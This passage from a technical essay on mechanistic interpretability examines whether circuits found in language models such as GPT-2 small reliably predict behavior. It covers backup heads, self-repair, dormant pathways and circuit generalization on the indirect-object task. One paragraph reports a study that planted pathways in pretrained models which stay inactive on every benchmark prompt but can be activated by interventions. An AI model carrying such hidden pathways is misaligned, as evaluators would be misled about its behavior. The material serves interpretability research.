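*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily combining parts of natural states can produce an unnatural one. Suppose a layer's state consists of two numbers, and natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around zero. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. But if researchers combine the first number from (1, 0) with the second from (0, 1), they get (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the center and outside the disc. Swapping single numbers is guaranteed to give a natural state only if the natural states fill a box whose sides line up with the axes.

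Resample ablation carries a similar risk, because an output taken from another prompt may never occur together with the rest of the residual stream.

Some unnatural states are harmless because their differences from natural states don't affect later layers. Others activate what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, which is inactive on natural inputs but influences the output after an intervention. Their example is a small network with three hidden units that outputs class A whenever the units' total activity is above zero. Each natural class A input activates one of two units, natural class B inputs activate none, and the third unit is inactive on both.

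A researcher tries to change the network's output from B to A by adding the average difference between the classes to its internal state. For one of the two B inputs, this activates only the third unit. The network outputs A, as the researcher expected, but through a unit that neither class activates naturally. Moving the altered state back into the range of natural class A states deactivates the third unit, and the output stays B.

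Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted pathways in pretrained language models. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models behaved as before, but interventions could activate them. One such intervention, distributed alignment search, learns which part of a model's state to swap to get a particular answer. In tests on a gender task where the planted pathways were visible in the activity of individual units, 81% to 100% of this method's successes depended mainly on those pathways.

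Nobody tuned the name-mover ablation to produce the right answer, so these percentages don't measure how often ablation misleads. But Liu's models are proof that a pathway can stay dormant throughout a benchmark and still respond to an intervention.

Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on what researchers want to conclude. The ablation evidence against premise 2 mostly holds despite the objection, because that premise is false if a second pathway exists at all. The same evidence is much weaker against premise 3, which depends on what the model does on real prompts.

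Rescaling explains little of the backups' response in GPT-2 small. When Gong and colleagues held the scale factors at their normal values during the ablations, the known backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance, while the average growth of the other heads fell below zero. The backups also respond gradually as the name movers weaken. This matters on unmodified inputs because a real prompt is more likely to weaken a name mover by a quarter than to turn it off completely.

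However, the backups may respond mainly to large and unnatural changes. When Ahmad and colleagues moved two name movers between the values they take on matched real sentences, most of the measured backups responded weakly or not at all. This change made the name movers favor the other name instead of weakening them, so it did not directly test takeover.

### What counts as inactive

Researchers use "inactive" in at least four senses, and a head can be inactive in one sense but not in another.

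| Sense | What researchers measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Attention parked on a filler token | Average attention to the first token | The head may still write a sizable output |
| Small output | Length of the vector the head produces | A large output may be irrelevant to the task |
| Small direct effect | What the head itself adds to the answer's score | The head may work through later heads |
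| Small single-ablation effect | Change in the score when only that head is ablated | Later heads may compensate |

The first sense arises because a head's attention weights must add up to 1, even when no earlier token is useful. The head then often puts most of its attention on the first token, whose value vector is usually close to zero, so the head adds very little to the residual stream.

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested how well this pattern identifies heads that a model can do without. They scored the heads of 14 models in 12 ways, based on attention, value vectors or output size. They then had the models answer multiple-choice exam questions with the outputs of apparently inactive heads set to zero, choosing those heads separately for each input.

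When heads were selected by attention to the first token, fewer than 5% on average could be removed while keeping accuracy within 1% of normal. With the best of the other scores for each model, about 12% could be removed. The most reliable score was a head's output size relative to other heads in the same layer, which ranked among the three best scores in 13 of the 14 models. In Llama 3.1 8B, for any two scores, at most 58% of the heads selected by either one were selected by both.

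How much an IOI head appears to contribute depends on the measure. Backup head 10.2 is active when measured by attention and output size, but its direct effect is small because it copies both names. The name movers have large direct effects but small ablation effects. Direct effect is the most useful measure for detecting takeover, because researchers can calculate it for each prompt without ablating anything.

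### Heads that are active only on some text

A head can be inactive on every tested prompt because none of those prompts requires what it does. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, found a clear example in Llama 2 7B. Head 16.25 attends mostly to the first token on Wikipedia text but to other tokens on code from GitHub. Setting its output to zero made the model's predictions much worse on code but had little effect on Wikipedia text.

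Guo and colleagues chose this head because the condition that activates it is easy to interpret, and report that many other heads also depend on context. However, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues note that the ablation experiment covered only three heads.

A researcher who used only encyclopedia articles to look for a circuit could miss a head that matters for code. This is a problem for premise 3, but it isn't takeover, because head 16.25 can become active without another head failing.

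Guo and colleagues also trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text. In this text, the next character usually depends only on the current one, but after any of three trigger characters, it repeats the character just before the trigger. The model's only attention head learned this copying and was dormant on non-trigger characters, while the MLP layer learned everything else.

When the researchers set the MLP layer's output to zero, predictions after non-trigger characters became almost random. The head did not take over for the MLP layer, and it could not have responded to the change, because attention runs before the MLP within a layer. A dormant head is therefore not necessarily a backup for the active component.

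Some apparent switching may also come from the choice of measure. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared which heads were inactive in a version of OLMo-2 7B on three benchmarks. When they used attention to the first token to identify inactive heads, these were concentrated in later layers on one benchmark, while large shares of the heads in early layers were inactive on another. When they used output size instead, each layer's share of inactive heads was similar on all three. Individual heads within a layer could still have switched, but attention patterns alone are poor evidence that they did. The case for head 16.25 is stronger because the ablation results agree with the attention pattern.

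The most relevant observation for GPT-2 small is Rushing and Nanda's report that backup name movers sometimes move names when the model reads more general text. This partly answers their own objection about unnatural states, since it shows that ordinary inputs can activate these heads. But they give no figures, and the observation doesn't show what the name movers were doing at the time. The backups may have been filling in for weak name movers, or the name movers may have been working normally while the backups added to their work or handled names that the backups usually handle.

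### Different signals and different circuits

A head that is active on two prompts may be responding to different information in each. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt using a method called ACC++. For each head in the trace, ACC++ looks for the signals from earlier components that made the head attend to a particular token, by calculating which signals would have to be absent for the attention weight to fall below a threshold.

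The method needs only one ordinary run of the model. No altered state passes into later layers, so the objection about unnatural states is much weaker here.

Franco and colleagues traced circuits on IOI prompts with the two names in either order and with 15 wordings, using only prompts that the model answered correctly. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear groups by name order, and wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller groups by wording.

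Name mover 9.9 appeared in both of GPT-2 small's groups, but very different signals directed its attention in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads marked "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and head 9.9 attended to the name with that mark. This cue can't identify the right name when that name comes first. In those sentences, the head relied on more general signals about repeated or parallel structure.

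These descriptions are tentative. Another language model wrote them, and 63% of the GPT-2 small signals received a description that passed the researchers' statistical test. But Franco and colleagues measured the difference between the two groups directly from the signals, so it does not depend on the descriptions.

The same pattern appeared in mGPT, a multilingual model, where IOI circuits in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese grouped first by sentence structure and then by language. The components were largely the same in each language, but some of the signals between them were language-specific.

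Gong and colleagues measured 89% self-repair in GPT-2 small, using only sentences in which the correct name comes first. Head 9.9 depends on different signals when the order is reversed. The backup heads may too, so the 89% figure may not hold for sentences with the reversed order.

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) found that changing the form of a task can also change which connections matter. They created 32 variants of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to the IOI sentence or replacing its names with single letters. In GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, they identified a circuit for each variant the model could do reasonably well and tested it on related variants.

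| Did the circuits work on each other's variant? | All tasks and models | IOI in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Both did | 43 pairs | 0 pairs |
| Only one did | 86 pairs | 6 pairs |
| Neither did | 7 pairs | 1 pair |

In one task, Qwen2.5-7B read which object was in which box and then had to name the object in a particular box. Its circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

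If only one of two circuits works on both variants, one mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap. For example, in Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit from a group of mostly three-number addition problems also worked for two-number problems, but the reverse was not true. An evaluator who finds a circuit on simple prompts therefore has less reason to expect it to work on complex ones.

Premise 3 seems to fail for some ordinary variations in a prompt, whether or not the model has backups. But each circuit kept only 5% of the model's connections, so a failure could mean that the new variant uses a different mechanism or just needs a few more connections. Rai and colleagues also ablated everything outside the circuit, which again risks creating unnatural states.

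They found that one faithful circuit can contain two mechanisms, which is a problem for premise 1 as well. When they ran circuit discovery in Llama 3.1 8B on an even mixture of addition and box questions, the resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit from addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit from boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. Of the combined circuit's connections, 55% appeared only in the box circuit and 15% only in the addition circuit. A circuit recovered from a large set of prompts may therefore include parts that many of those prompts don't use.

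Rai and colleagues propose sorting prompts by which connections matter for each one, then finding a circuit for each group. This largely separated the variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit worked on the other's variant. For the remaining pairs, the circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups. The researchers set the number of variants to look for within each task, which an evaluator would not normally know. They treat the groups as hypotheses about different mechanisms.

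Such differences do not show that one pathway takes over when another fails. A model may have learned one way to handle two-person sentences and another for three-person sentences, but be unable to substitute one for the other.

### Whether backups fill in on real inputs

Without an ablation, a backup takes over only if the primary heads contribute less than usual on a real input and the backup contributes more as a result. There is little direct evidence that this happens.

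The closest evidence comes from *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026), which studies how intact models produce right answers from damaged text. Garg and Beck tested five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on questions with missing or replaced words, scrambled spelling or irrelevant sentences. They also trained small attention-only transformers on undamaged number sequences, then tested them on sequences with some numbers corrupted. The larger of these, with 10 layers, still gave the right answer about half the time when 40% of the numbers were corrupted.

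To find out where the recovery happened, Garg and Beck replaced parts of the model's activity on the damaged sequence with its activity on the original. In the first layer of the 10-layer model, this replacement had about 20 times more effect at corrupted positions than at clean ones. By the fourth or fifth layer, it had more effect at clean positions, and in the late layers nearly all of the effect was at the position where the model makes its prediction. These results show where the relevant information is at each stage, but not whether different heads are processing it.

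They also ablated four, six or all eight heads in one layer at a time. Averaged over layers, accuracy stayed close to normal, so recovery did not seem to depend on the heads in any single layer. But an average can hide one important layer. The ablations may also have caused self-repair, in which case they would not show which heads the intact model used.

A simpler explanation, which needs no backup heads, is that the usual heads rely on redundancy in the input. In a sequence such as 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, many pairs of numbers give the step size, so these heads could work it out from the undamaged pairs.

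When the 10-layer model recovered from a damaged sequence, its state at the final position stayed close to its state on the undamaged sequence, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. When it failed to recover, the similarity dropped to about 0.40 by the last layer. The high similarity during recovery is consistent with the usual pathway still working, although a backup that wrote the same answer could also keep the states similar. Garg and Beck describe recovery from damaged inputs as related to self-repair but distinct from it.

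GPT-2 Medium performs poorly on the color task because some of its heads fail on unmodified inputs and nothing adequately replaces them. But the failing heads are the ones that suppress wrong answers, a function that seems to have weak backups in GPT-2 small, so the result doesn't show what would happen if name movers failed.

Ablating the name movers probably makes it unusually easy for their backups to take over, because it leaves intact the earlier signals that both groups depend on. A real prompt might disrupt those signals. For example, if a sentence misspelled "John" the second time, the duplicate token heads might fail to detect the repetition, which would weaken both the name movers and their backups.

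A backup would be more useful if the problem affected only the name movers, for example if they copied a rare name poorly but the backup copied it well. We don't know how often real failures are of this kind, so the amount of repair after an ablation may overstate how much backups would help on real inputs.

### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could test for takeover by running the intact GPT-2 small on several thousand unmodified prompts. For each prompt, they would measure the combined direct effect of the three name movers on the logit difference, and that of the six known backups that can respond to them. They would then sort the prompts by the name movers' effect and check whether the backups' effect rises as the name movers' effect falls.

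When Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers, the backups replaced 44% of the lost contribution. If the backups respond the same way when the name movers are naturally weak, B should rise by roughly 0.44 for every one-point fall in P.

A simple comparison across all prompts could be misleading. A confusing sentence might weaken the name movers and backups together, which would hide any takeover. Or some sentences might suit the backups and not the name movers, which would look like takeover even if neither group responded to the other. Researchers should therefore compare prompts that are nearly identical, with the same template and name order but different names or objects. They could then fit

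B = a + βP + γS + error,

where a is a separate baseline for each group of similar prompts and S is the strength of the signal from the S-inhibition heads, which both the name movers and the backups use. The important number is β. A value near −0.44 would suggest that the backups respond on real prompts much as they do after an ablation. A value near zero would suggest that they don't respond to the name movers' natural variation, and a positive value would mean that the two groups tend to strengthen and weaken together.

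As an invented example, suppose that changing one name lowers P from 2.5 to 1.5 and raises B from 0.6 to 1.0, with S unchanged. This pair of prompts would suggest a β of −0.4.

Researchers would need to include prompts that the model gets wrong. If they kept only prompts it gets right, then whenever the name movers were weak, something else would have favored the right name. B could then look higher on those prompts even if the backups never responded to the name movers. Researchers would also need to use the same scale factor for every prompt, because rescaling changes P and B together. Finally, they would need to measure the negative name movers separately, because those heads can partly offset a loss by suppressing the right name less.

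A negative β would show only a correlation. To test for a causal link, researchers could take prompts with weak name movers and scale those heads' outputs up to the average for similar prompts. If the backups were compensating, B should fall. Researchers could then leave the name movers weak and scale the backups down to the level they have when the name movers are strong. If the model now gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one, its original answer had depended on the takeover.

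These steps still alter the model's internal state, but much less than removing whole groups of heads does. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves a model from its natural states and testing whether the effect changes with context. Both checks would be useful here.

The test also needs enough prompts on which the name movers are weak. Standard IOI sentences may include too few, so researchers might have to add longer passages, rare names and ordinary text in which names recur. If the name movers were almost never weak even then, backup pathways would have few chances to take over on this task, which would support premise 3 for the name-moving step.

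The experiment would need little compute, since Gong and colleagues report that their main GPT-2 small experiments can run without a GPU. For most behaviors in larger models, though, researchers would have to identify the primary heads and their backups before they could measure P or B.

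## Whether prompts that share a circuit get the same behavior

According to premise 4, if the same circuit produces a behavior on two prompts, the behavior is of the same kind on both. The most direct test is to find different prompts that use the same circuit and compare the model's answers. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) reports this test for the IOI task in GPT-2 small.

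In a standard IOI prompt, only the wrong name repeats. Nainani and colleagues created a variant, DoubleIO, by inserting "Mary was happy" before the final sentence, so that both names occur twice. A second variant, TripleIO, also includes "Mary sat on a bench", so "Mary" occurs three times and "John" twice. "Mary" is still the right answer in both. A procedure that drops every repeated name fails on both variants because no name remains.

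The researchers generated 200 prompts of each kind and searched for the circuit again on each variant, using Wang and colleagues' path patching method.

| | Standard IOI | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in the circuit | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| Heads shared with the original circuit | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Connections in the circuit | 110 | 120 | 130 |
| Connections shared with the original circuit | 100% | 92% | 85% |
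| Whole model's logit difference | 3.48 | 2.12 | 1.23 |
| Whole model's odds for the right name | 33 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 3.4 to 1 |

The model's circuits for the standard prompts and TripleIO would count as the same by most criteria. They share more than the 78% of heads that Merullo and colleagues found in common between IOI and the color task. Yet the odds for the right name were almost ten times lower on TripleIO.

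This counts against premise 4 only if an evaluator defines the behavior precisely. The premise holds for all three kinds of prompt if the behavior is "favors the indirect object on average", but the shared circuit poorly predicts how strongly the model favors the indirect object or how often the model will fail.

The drop comes from the added connections, not from backup heads. On a standard prompt, the duplicate token heads detect only that "John" repeats. On DoubleIO they also detect that "Mary" repeats, and that signal reaches the S-inhibition heads, which partly suppress "Mary", the correct answer. The ten new connections carry the signal from the second "Mary" through the three duplicate token heads and the two previous token heads. TripleIO adds ten more connections for the third "Mary".

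On both variants, the original three name movers were as important as before, and no other head had a direct effect large enough to count as one. A smaller shift toward the eight known backups could have gone unnoticed, because they are already among the circuit's 26 heads.

On DoubleIO, the model also did better when the correct name came first. Nainani and colleagues traced this to previous token head 2.2, which responds mostly to whichever name appears first. So even within one variant, the same circuit can favor the correct name more or less strongly depending on name order.

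### Why the circuit alone gives a poor forecast

An evaluator might try to predict the model's behavior on the new prompts by running the original circuit on them with everything else ablated. The circuit alone had a logit difference of 2.72 on DoubleIO and 3.17 on TripleIO, or odds of 15 to 1 and 24 to 1. The full model's odds were 8 to 1 and 3.4 to 1, so the circuit's odds were too high on both and further off on TripleIO, where the model did worse.

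Nainani and colleagues call the cause S2 hacking, after the label for the second occurrence of the subject. When Wang and colleagues mapped the circuit, "John" was the only name that repeated, so of the paths into the duplicate token heads, they kept only those from the second "John". Running the circuit alone replaces all other paths with averages, which removes the evidence that "Mary" repeats too. The remaining heads receive a signal about only one repeated name, which is always the wrong answer, so the ablation itself indicates which name is correct.

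The effect is visible in individual heads. On DoubleIO prompts, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John" in the whole model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the isolated circuit. Two other S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attend much more to "John" even in the whole model, which may be why the model still usually ranks the right name higher.

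Restoring the missing connections reduced the circuit's error much more on TripleIO than on DoubleIO. On TripleIO, the circuit's logit difference went from 1.95 points too high to 0.25 too low. On DoubleIO, it went from 0.60 too high to 0.50 too low, so the size of the error barely changed. The added connections explain why the model does worse on these prompts, but they don't fully explain how much worse.

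A good faithfulness score on the original prompts did not predict any of this. The evaluator could measure faithfulness again on the new prompts, but that requires running the whole model on them, which would show its behavior anyway.

### Evidence that consistent circuits predict performance

Other research suggests that a model's circuits do carry information about how well it will generalize. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, starts by giving every connection e in the model an importance score,

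c(e) = average of [L(model without e) − L(whole model)],

where L is a measure of performance and the average covers the prompts in one subtask, such as adding two three-digit numbers. To compare two subtasks, Sun ranks all the connections by importance in each and calculates the correlation K between the rankings. If four connections rank 1, 2, 3, 4 in one subtask and 1, 2, 4, 3 in the other, K is 0.8.

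Two subtasks have equivalent circuits at level α if K is at least α. A model is ε-circuit stable on a task if

average K between two randomly chosen subtasks > ε

for every way of dividing up the task that the researcher considers.

Sun applied this to Gemma 2 2B, using 64 addition subtasks in which each number had between one and eight digits. At α = 0.4, all 64 formed a single group. At α = 0.6, they split into about five groups, mainly by whether the first number was longer, the second was longer, or the two were about the same length.

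The order of two numbers doesn't affect their sum, so a model that had learned addition as a general rule should handle both orders the same way. Gemma's circuits differed between the two orders, and on 1,000 problems per subtask it was more accurate when the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20%. Accuracy changed smoothly within a group of equivalent subtasks but could drop sharply between groups, for example when one of two six-digit numbers gained a digit.

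This is reasonable evidence that performance can change along with the circuit. It doesn't show that one change causes the other, since a harder problem might affect both.

In a second case study, Sun gave phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, logical expressions with and without parentheses. When the only operator was "not", parentheses didn't change the right answer, but the model used different circuits with and without them, and its performance fell by 40% when they were added. When the expressions also contained "and", the circuits again differed, but performance stayed fairly steady. Sun considers a different circuit appropriate in this case because parentheses can change the order of evaluation.

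The circuits therefore differed in both cases, but there was a large drop in one and little change in the other. To interpret a difference between circuits, an evaluator would need to know in advance whether the two prompts call for the same procedure. That is easy to determine for logic but much harder for a behavior such as giving honest advice.

Sun also found that chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, raised both accuracy and circuit stability in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on a sports quiz. The subtasks were random portions of one dataset, so the result shows that circuits varied less between samples, but it doesn't show whether they varied less between different kinds of question.

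Sun's measure would miss a dormant backup, as would other measures that remove one connection at a time. A highly stable model could therefore still have a second pathway that behaves differently.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested the link between mechanism and behavior more directly than by comparing lists of components. They checked whether the model still computed the intermediate values it needs for a task, such as whether a price is above a lower limit.

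Their strongest method, counterfactual simulation, has three steps:

1. On familiar prompts that the model answers correctly, find the part of its internal state V that holds the intermediate value.
2. Run the model on a new prompt, copy V from that run, and insert it into runs on many of the familiar prompts.
3. Measure how often the model now gives the answer it gave on the new prompt.

If it usually does, the answer depended mainly on the intermediate value and little on other details of the new prompt. In symbols, the method estimates

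P(Y | V) = average over B of P(Y | V, B),

where Y is the answer and B is everything in the internal state apart from V. A high value predicts that the model's answer on the new prompt is correct.

Huang and colleagues tested this method on five tasks with altered prompts, such as IOI prompts with names from another language or prompts with a lira sign in place of a dollar sign. It improved AUC-ROC by an average of 13.84% over earlier ways of predicting correctness. AUC-ROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one.

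This is the best support for a version of premise 4 in which prompts share a mechanism only if the model also computes the right intermediate values on both. DoubleIO fits that version well, since the heads stayed the same while the signals between them changed. But researchers must already know the mechanism and run the model on each new prompt, so they can use the method to flag a doubtful answer but not to show that the model will behave as expected on prompts nobody has run. The method also finds V with distributed alignment search, which Liu showed can succeed by activating pathways that are dormant on natural inputs.

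### How much a shared circuit says depends on its parts

Two prompts may share a circuit only because the circuit is drawn coarsely. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 examples in six tasks, including addition, IOI and multiple-choice science questions, using five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. They drew the circuits at two levels of detail, one with attention heads and whole MLP layers as the parts and the other with individual MLP neurons. Each example's circuit contained the most important 10% of the parts, and a task's circuit contained those that appeared in at least half of its examples' circuits.

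| | Heads and MLP layers | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that is in the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

A second discovery method produced the same contrast. Circuits made of heads and layers recur reliably across examples, but they are hardly specific to the task. Ablating another task's circuit hurt performance almost as much as ablating the task's own circuit. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, and 14 of these were MLP layers that probably do general work for almost any prompt.

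This matters a great deal for premise 4. If addition and science questions largely share a circuit at this level, a shared circuit is weak evidence that two prompts will produce the same kind of behavior. A match at the level of neurons would be stronger evidence, but even two examples of the same task rarely match at that level.

A recurring circuit also doesn't mean that the model can do the task. Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B through its training and found that examples shared the most components within the first 32 billion tokens and fewer after that. The model's accuracy was around chance for most of training. They leave open whether high reuse on one task predicts generalization to related tasks.

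Another possible safeguard is to accept only circuits that don't depend on a researcher's choice of examples. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2026) provides a mathematical guarantee of this. Its method randomly deletes examples from the dataset, runs a circuit discovery algorithm on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. If the runs agree strongly enough about a component, the method certifies it as in or out of the circuit. It leaves out any component on which they disagree.

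With 99.9% confidence, no certified decision would then change if someone added, removed or replaced up to r examples, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

Here p is the chance of deleting each example and τ is the required level of agreement. With the usual settings for image models, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to a single example. Larger datasets and higher deletion rates allow values of r up to 59.

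The guarantee covers which components the algorithm selects, not what the model does on a new input. If the algorithm leaves out a dormant backup on every random sample, the method will certify that the backup is outside the circuit. The certificate would be valid, but the backup could still take over on a prompt unlike any in the dataset.

Anani and colleagues also found that certified circuits were more accurate than ordinary ones on unfamiliar data. On altered prompts from a harder version of IOI, a certified circuit in GPT-2 small scored 91%, compared with 85% for an ordinary circuit and 79% for the whole model. The gap between certified circuits and the whole model was far larger for an image model tested on difficult pictures, where the circuits scored 94% and the model 7%. An evaluator who trusted those circuits would expect the model to succeed on pictures it almost always gets wrong.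 The researchers tested each circuit only on pictures of its own category, so ablating everything else probably removed much of the support for competing answers, as in S2 hacking.

### Different circuits with the same behavior

A different circuit isn't reliable evidence of different behavior either. The 75 circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted for their copying task varied with how common the copied tokens were, but in Pythia 1.4B most of the variation came from repeating the circuit search. Two circuits from the same frequency band shared only 39% of their combined connections on average, compared with 37% for two circuits from different bands.

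To test whether the remaining differences mattered, the researchers started with the connections that all the circuits shared, added those found in only one band, and measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others. Connections that seemed to specialize in rare tokens helped almost as much with common ones. In Pythia 1.4B, accuracy rose by 75.6 points on the band the connections came from and by 73.3 points on the others, or 97% as much. In every model, the gain on the other bands was at least 81% as large.

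The researchers also swapped the model's internal state at the final position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in state at least 94% of the time. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement also found that different circuits worked well on each other's prompts.

Such a result could just mean that the tests can't detect real differences. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore built a case with two known mechanisms. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token of the prompt. One rule required the model to copy a token from earlier in the prompt, and the other required it to recall a memorized answer.

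Seven of ten models learned both the copying rule and the recall rule. In six of those seven, ablations confirmed that copying relied on attention heads and recall relied on MLP layers. In those six, connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. Circuits for different rules shared 21% of their connections, while circuits from repeated searches on the same rule shared 79%.

The control shows that the tests can tell apart two mechanisms that use clearly separate parts, but they might miss subtler differences. The discovery method makes one decision about each connection for all token positions, whereas the connections Nainani and colleagues added for DoubleIO differ from the original ones mainly in position. The method might therefore find no difference between the standard and DoubleIO circuits, even though the model's odds fell from 33:1 to 8:1.

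Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for circuits that overlap as little as possible. Their search rewards accuracy on the task and penalizes any connection that an earlier circuit already used. For IOI in GPT-2, they found one circuit with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289. The two shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections in either. With every other connection set to zero, each circuit favored the right name on every prompt. Across 20 such circuits, average accuracy was 99.6%, and only 11 connections appeared in all of them.

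Chen and colleagues argue that these circuits are not backups, because they are already active in the intact model. They have strong evidence that many successful circuits exist, but weaker evidence that the model uses each one as a separate mechanism. The search selects from about 32,500 connections and keeps any combination that gives the right answer when the rest of the model is ablated.

Their own theory suggests why many combinations would succeed. If the output is roughly a sum of contributions from individual connections, there are so many possible subsets that some with little in common will have nearly the same sum. Small differences between the sums won't change the answer as long as the right one leads by a clear margin. Many circuits can therefore pass the test even if the intact model doesn't contain many separate procedures.

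The overlap between circuits also depends on the test used to find them. With another discovery method, the least similar pair of IOI circuits shared only 6% of their connections when the circuits had to reproduce just the choice between the two names, but 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every word. Some of the differences between circuits therefore seem to result from too weak a test.

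One of the circuits has only three connections, which run from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. It chooses the right name 86.7% of the time. This is surprising because head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which normally makes the right name less likely.

A plausible explanation is that the circuit favors whichever name appears less often. The ablation removes the connections that determine where head 10.7 attends, so the head probably attends evenly to every word. It would then suppress "John" twice and "Mary" once, leaving "Mary" ahead. On a TripleIO prompt, the same process would suppress "Mary" more and favor "John", whereas the whole model still favors "Mary". If this explanation is right, two circuits can give the same answer on almost every standard prompt but opposite answers on other prompts, because they follow different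 rules.

Chen and colleagues also removed these three connections from the otherwise intact model. Removing any one left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. They conclude that no single connection is indispensable. The pattern is odd because the three connections form a chain, which removing any one already breaks. The damage from removing a second must therefore come from some other effect on the model.

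### Whether redundancy protects consistency

Redundancy can also support the original inference. An evaluator who cares only about a model's behavior may not mind if one pathway replaces another. For example, GPT-2 small still strongly favored the right name after its name movers were ablated. If an unusual prompt had the same effect as the ablation, different heads would produce the answer, so premise 3 would be false but the conclusion would still be true. Bayat Makou and colleagues compare this kind of redundancy to degeneracy in biology, where different structures perform the same function.

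The main objection is that a backup head may not do the same thing as the head it replaces. Self-repair is often partial and varies from token to token, and half of GPT-2 small's backup name movers do something different from the name movers in the intact model. Even if repair were complete on every tested prompt, we still wouldn't know what the backup does on other prompts.

As an invented example, suppose a model's primary pathway suppresses whichever name is the subject of the last sentence, while its backup suppresses whichever name occurs most often. On a standard IOI prompt, both would suppress "John".

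| Prompt | Mentions of Mary | Mentions of John | Primary's answer | Backup's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IOI | 1 | 2 | Mary | Mary |
| TripleIO | 3 | 2 | Mary | John |

A researcher could ablate the primary pathway on 10,000 standard prompts and see the backup answer "Mary" every time, but the model would still answer "John" if the primary failed on a TripleIO prompt. Testing more standard prompts would not expose the problem. The researcher would have to ablate the primary on prompts where the two rules disagree, which requires some idea of what the backup's rule might be.

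GPT-2 small's backup name movers use the same S-inhibition signal as the primary name movers, so they are probably more likely to follow the same rule than a fully independent backup would be. An independent backup is more likely to work when the primary heads fail, though.

The risk that a takeover changes the answer is

P(answer changes) = P(primary fails) × P(backup disagrees, given that the primary has failed).

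If the primary head fails on 2% of prompts and the backup head gives a different answer on 5% of those, the answer changes on 0.1% of prompts. Without a backup, the behavior could fail on the full 2%. So redundancy can make a model more reliable, as its defenders argue.

The second probability is hard to estimate. Ablating the primary on standard prompts shows how often the backup disagrees on prompts where the primary would have worked, but the prompts that make the primary fail may be unusual in ways that also affect the backup's answer. If the backup disagreed on half of those prompts instead of 5%, the overall risk would be 1%, ten times the estimate, and the results on standard prompts would be the same.
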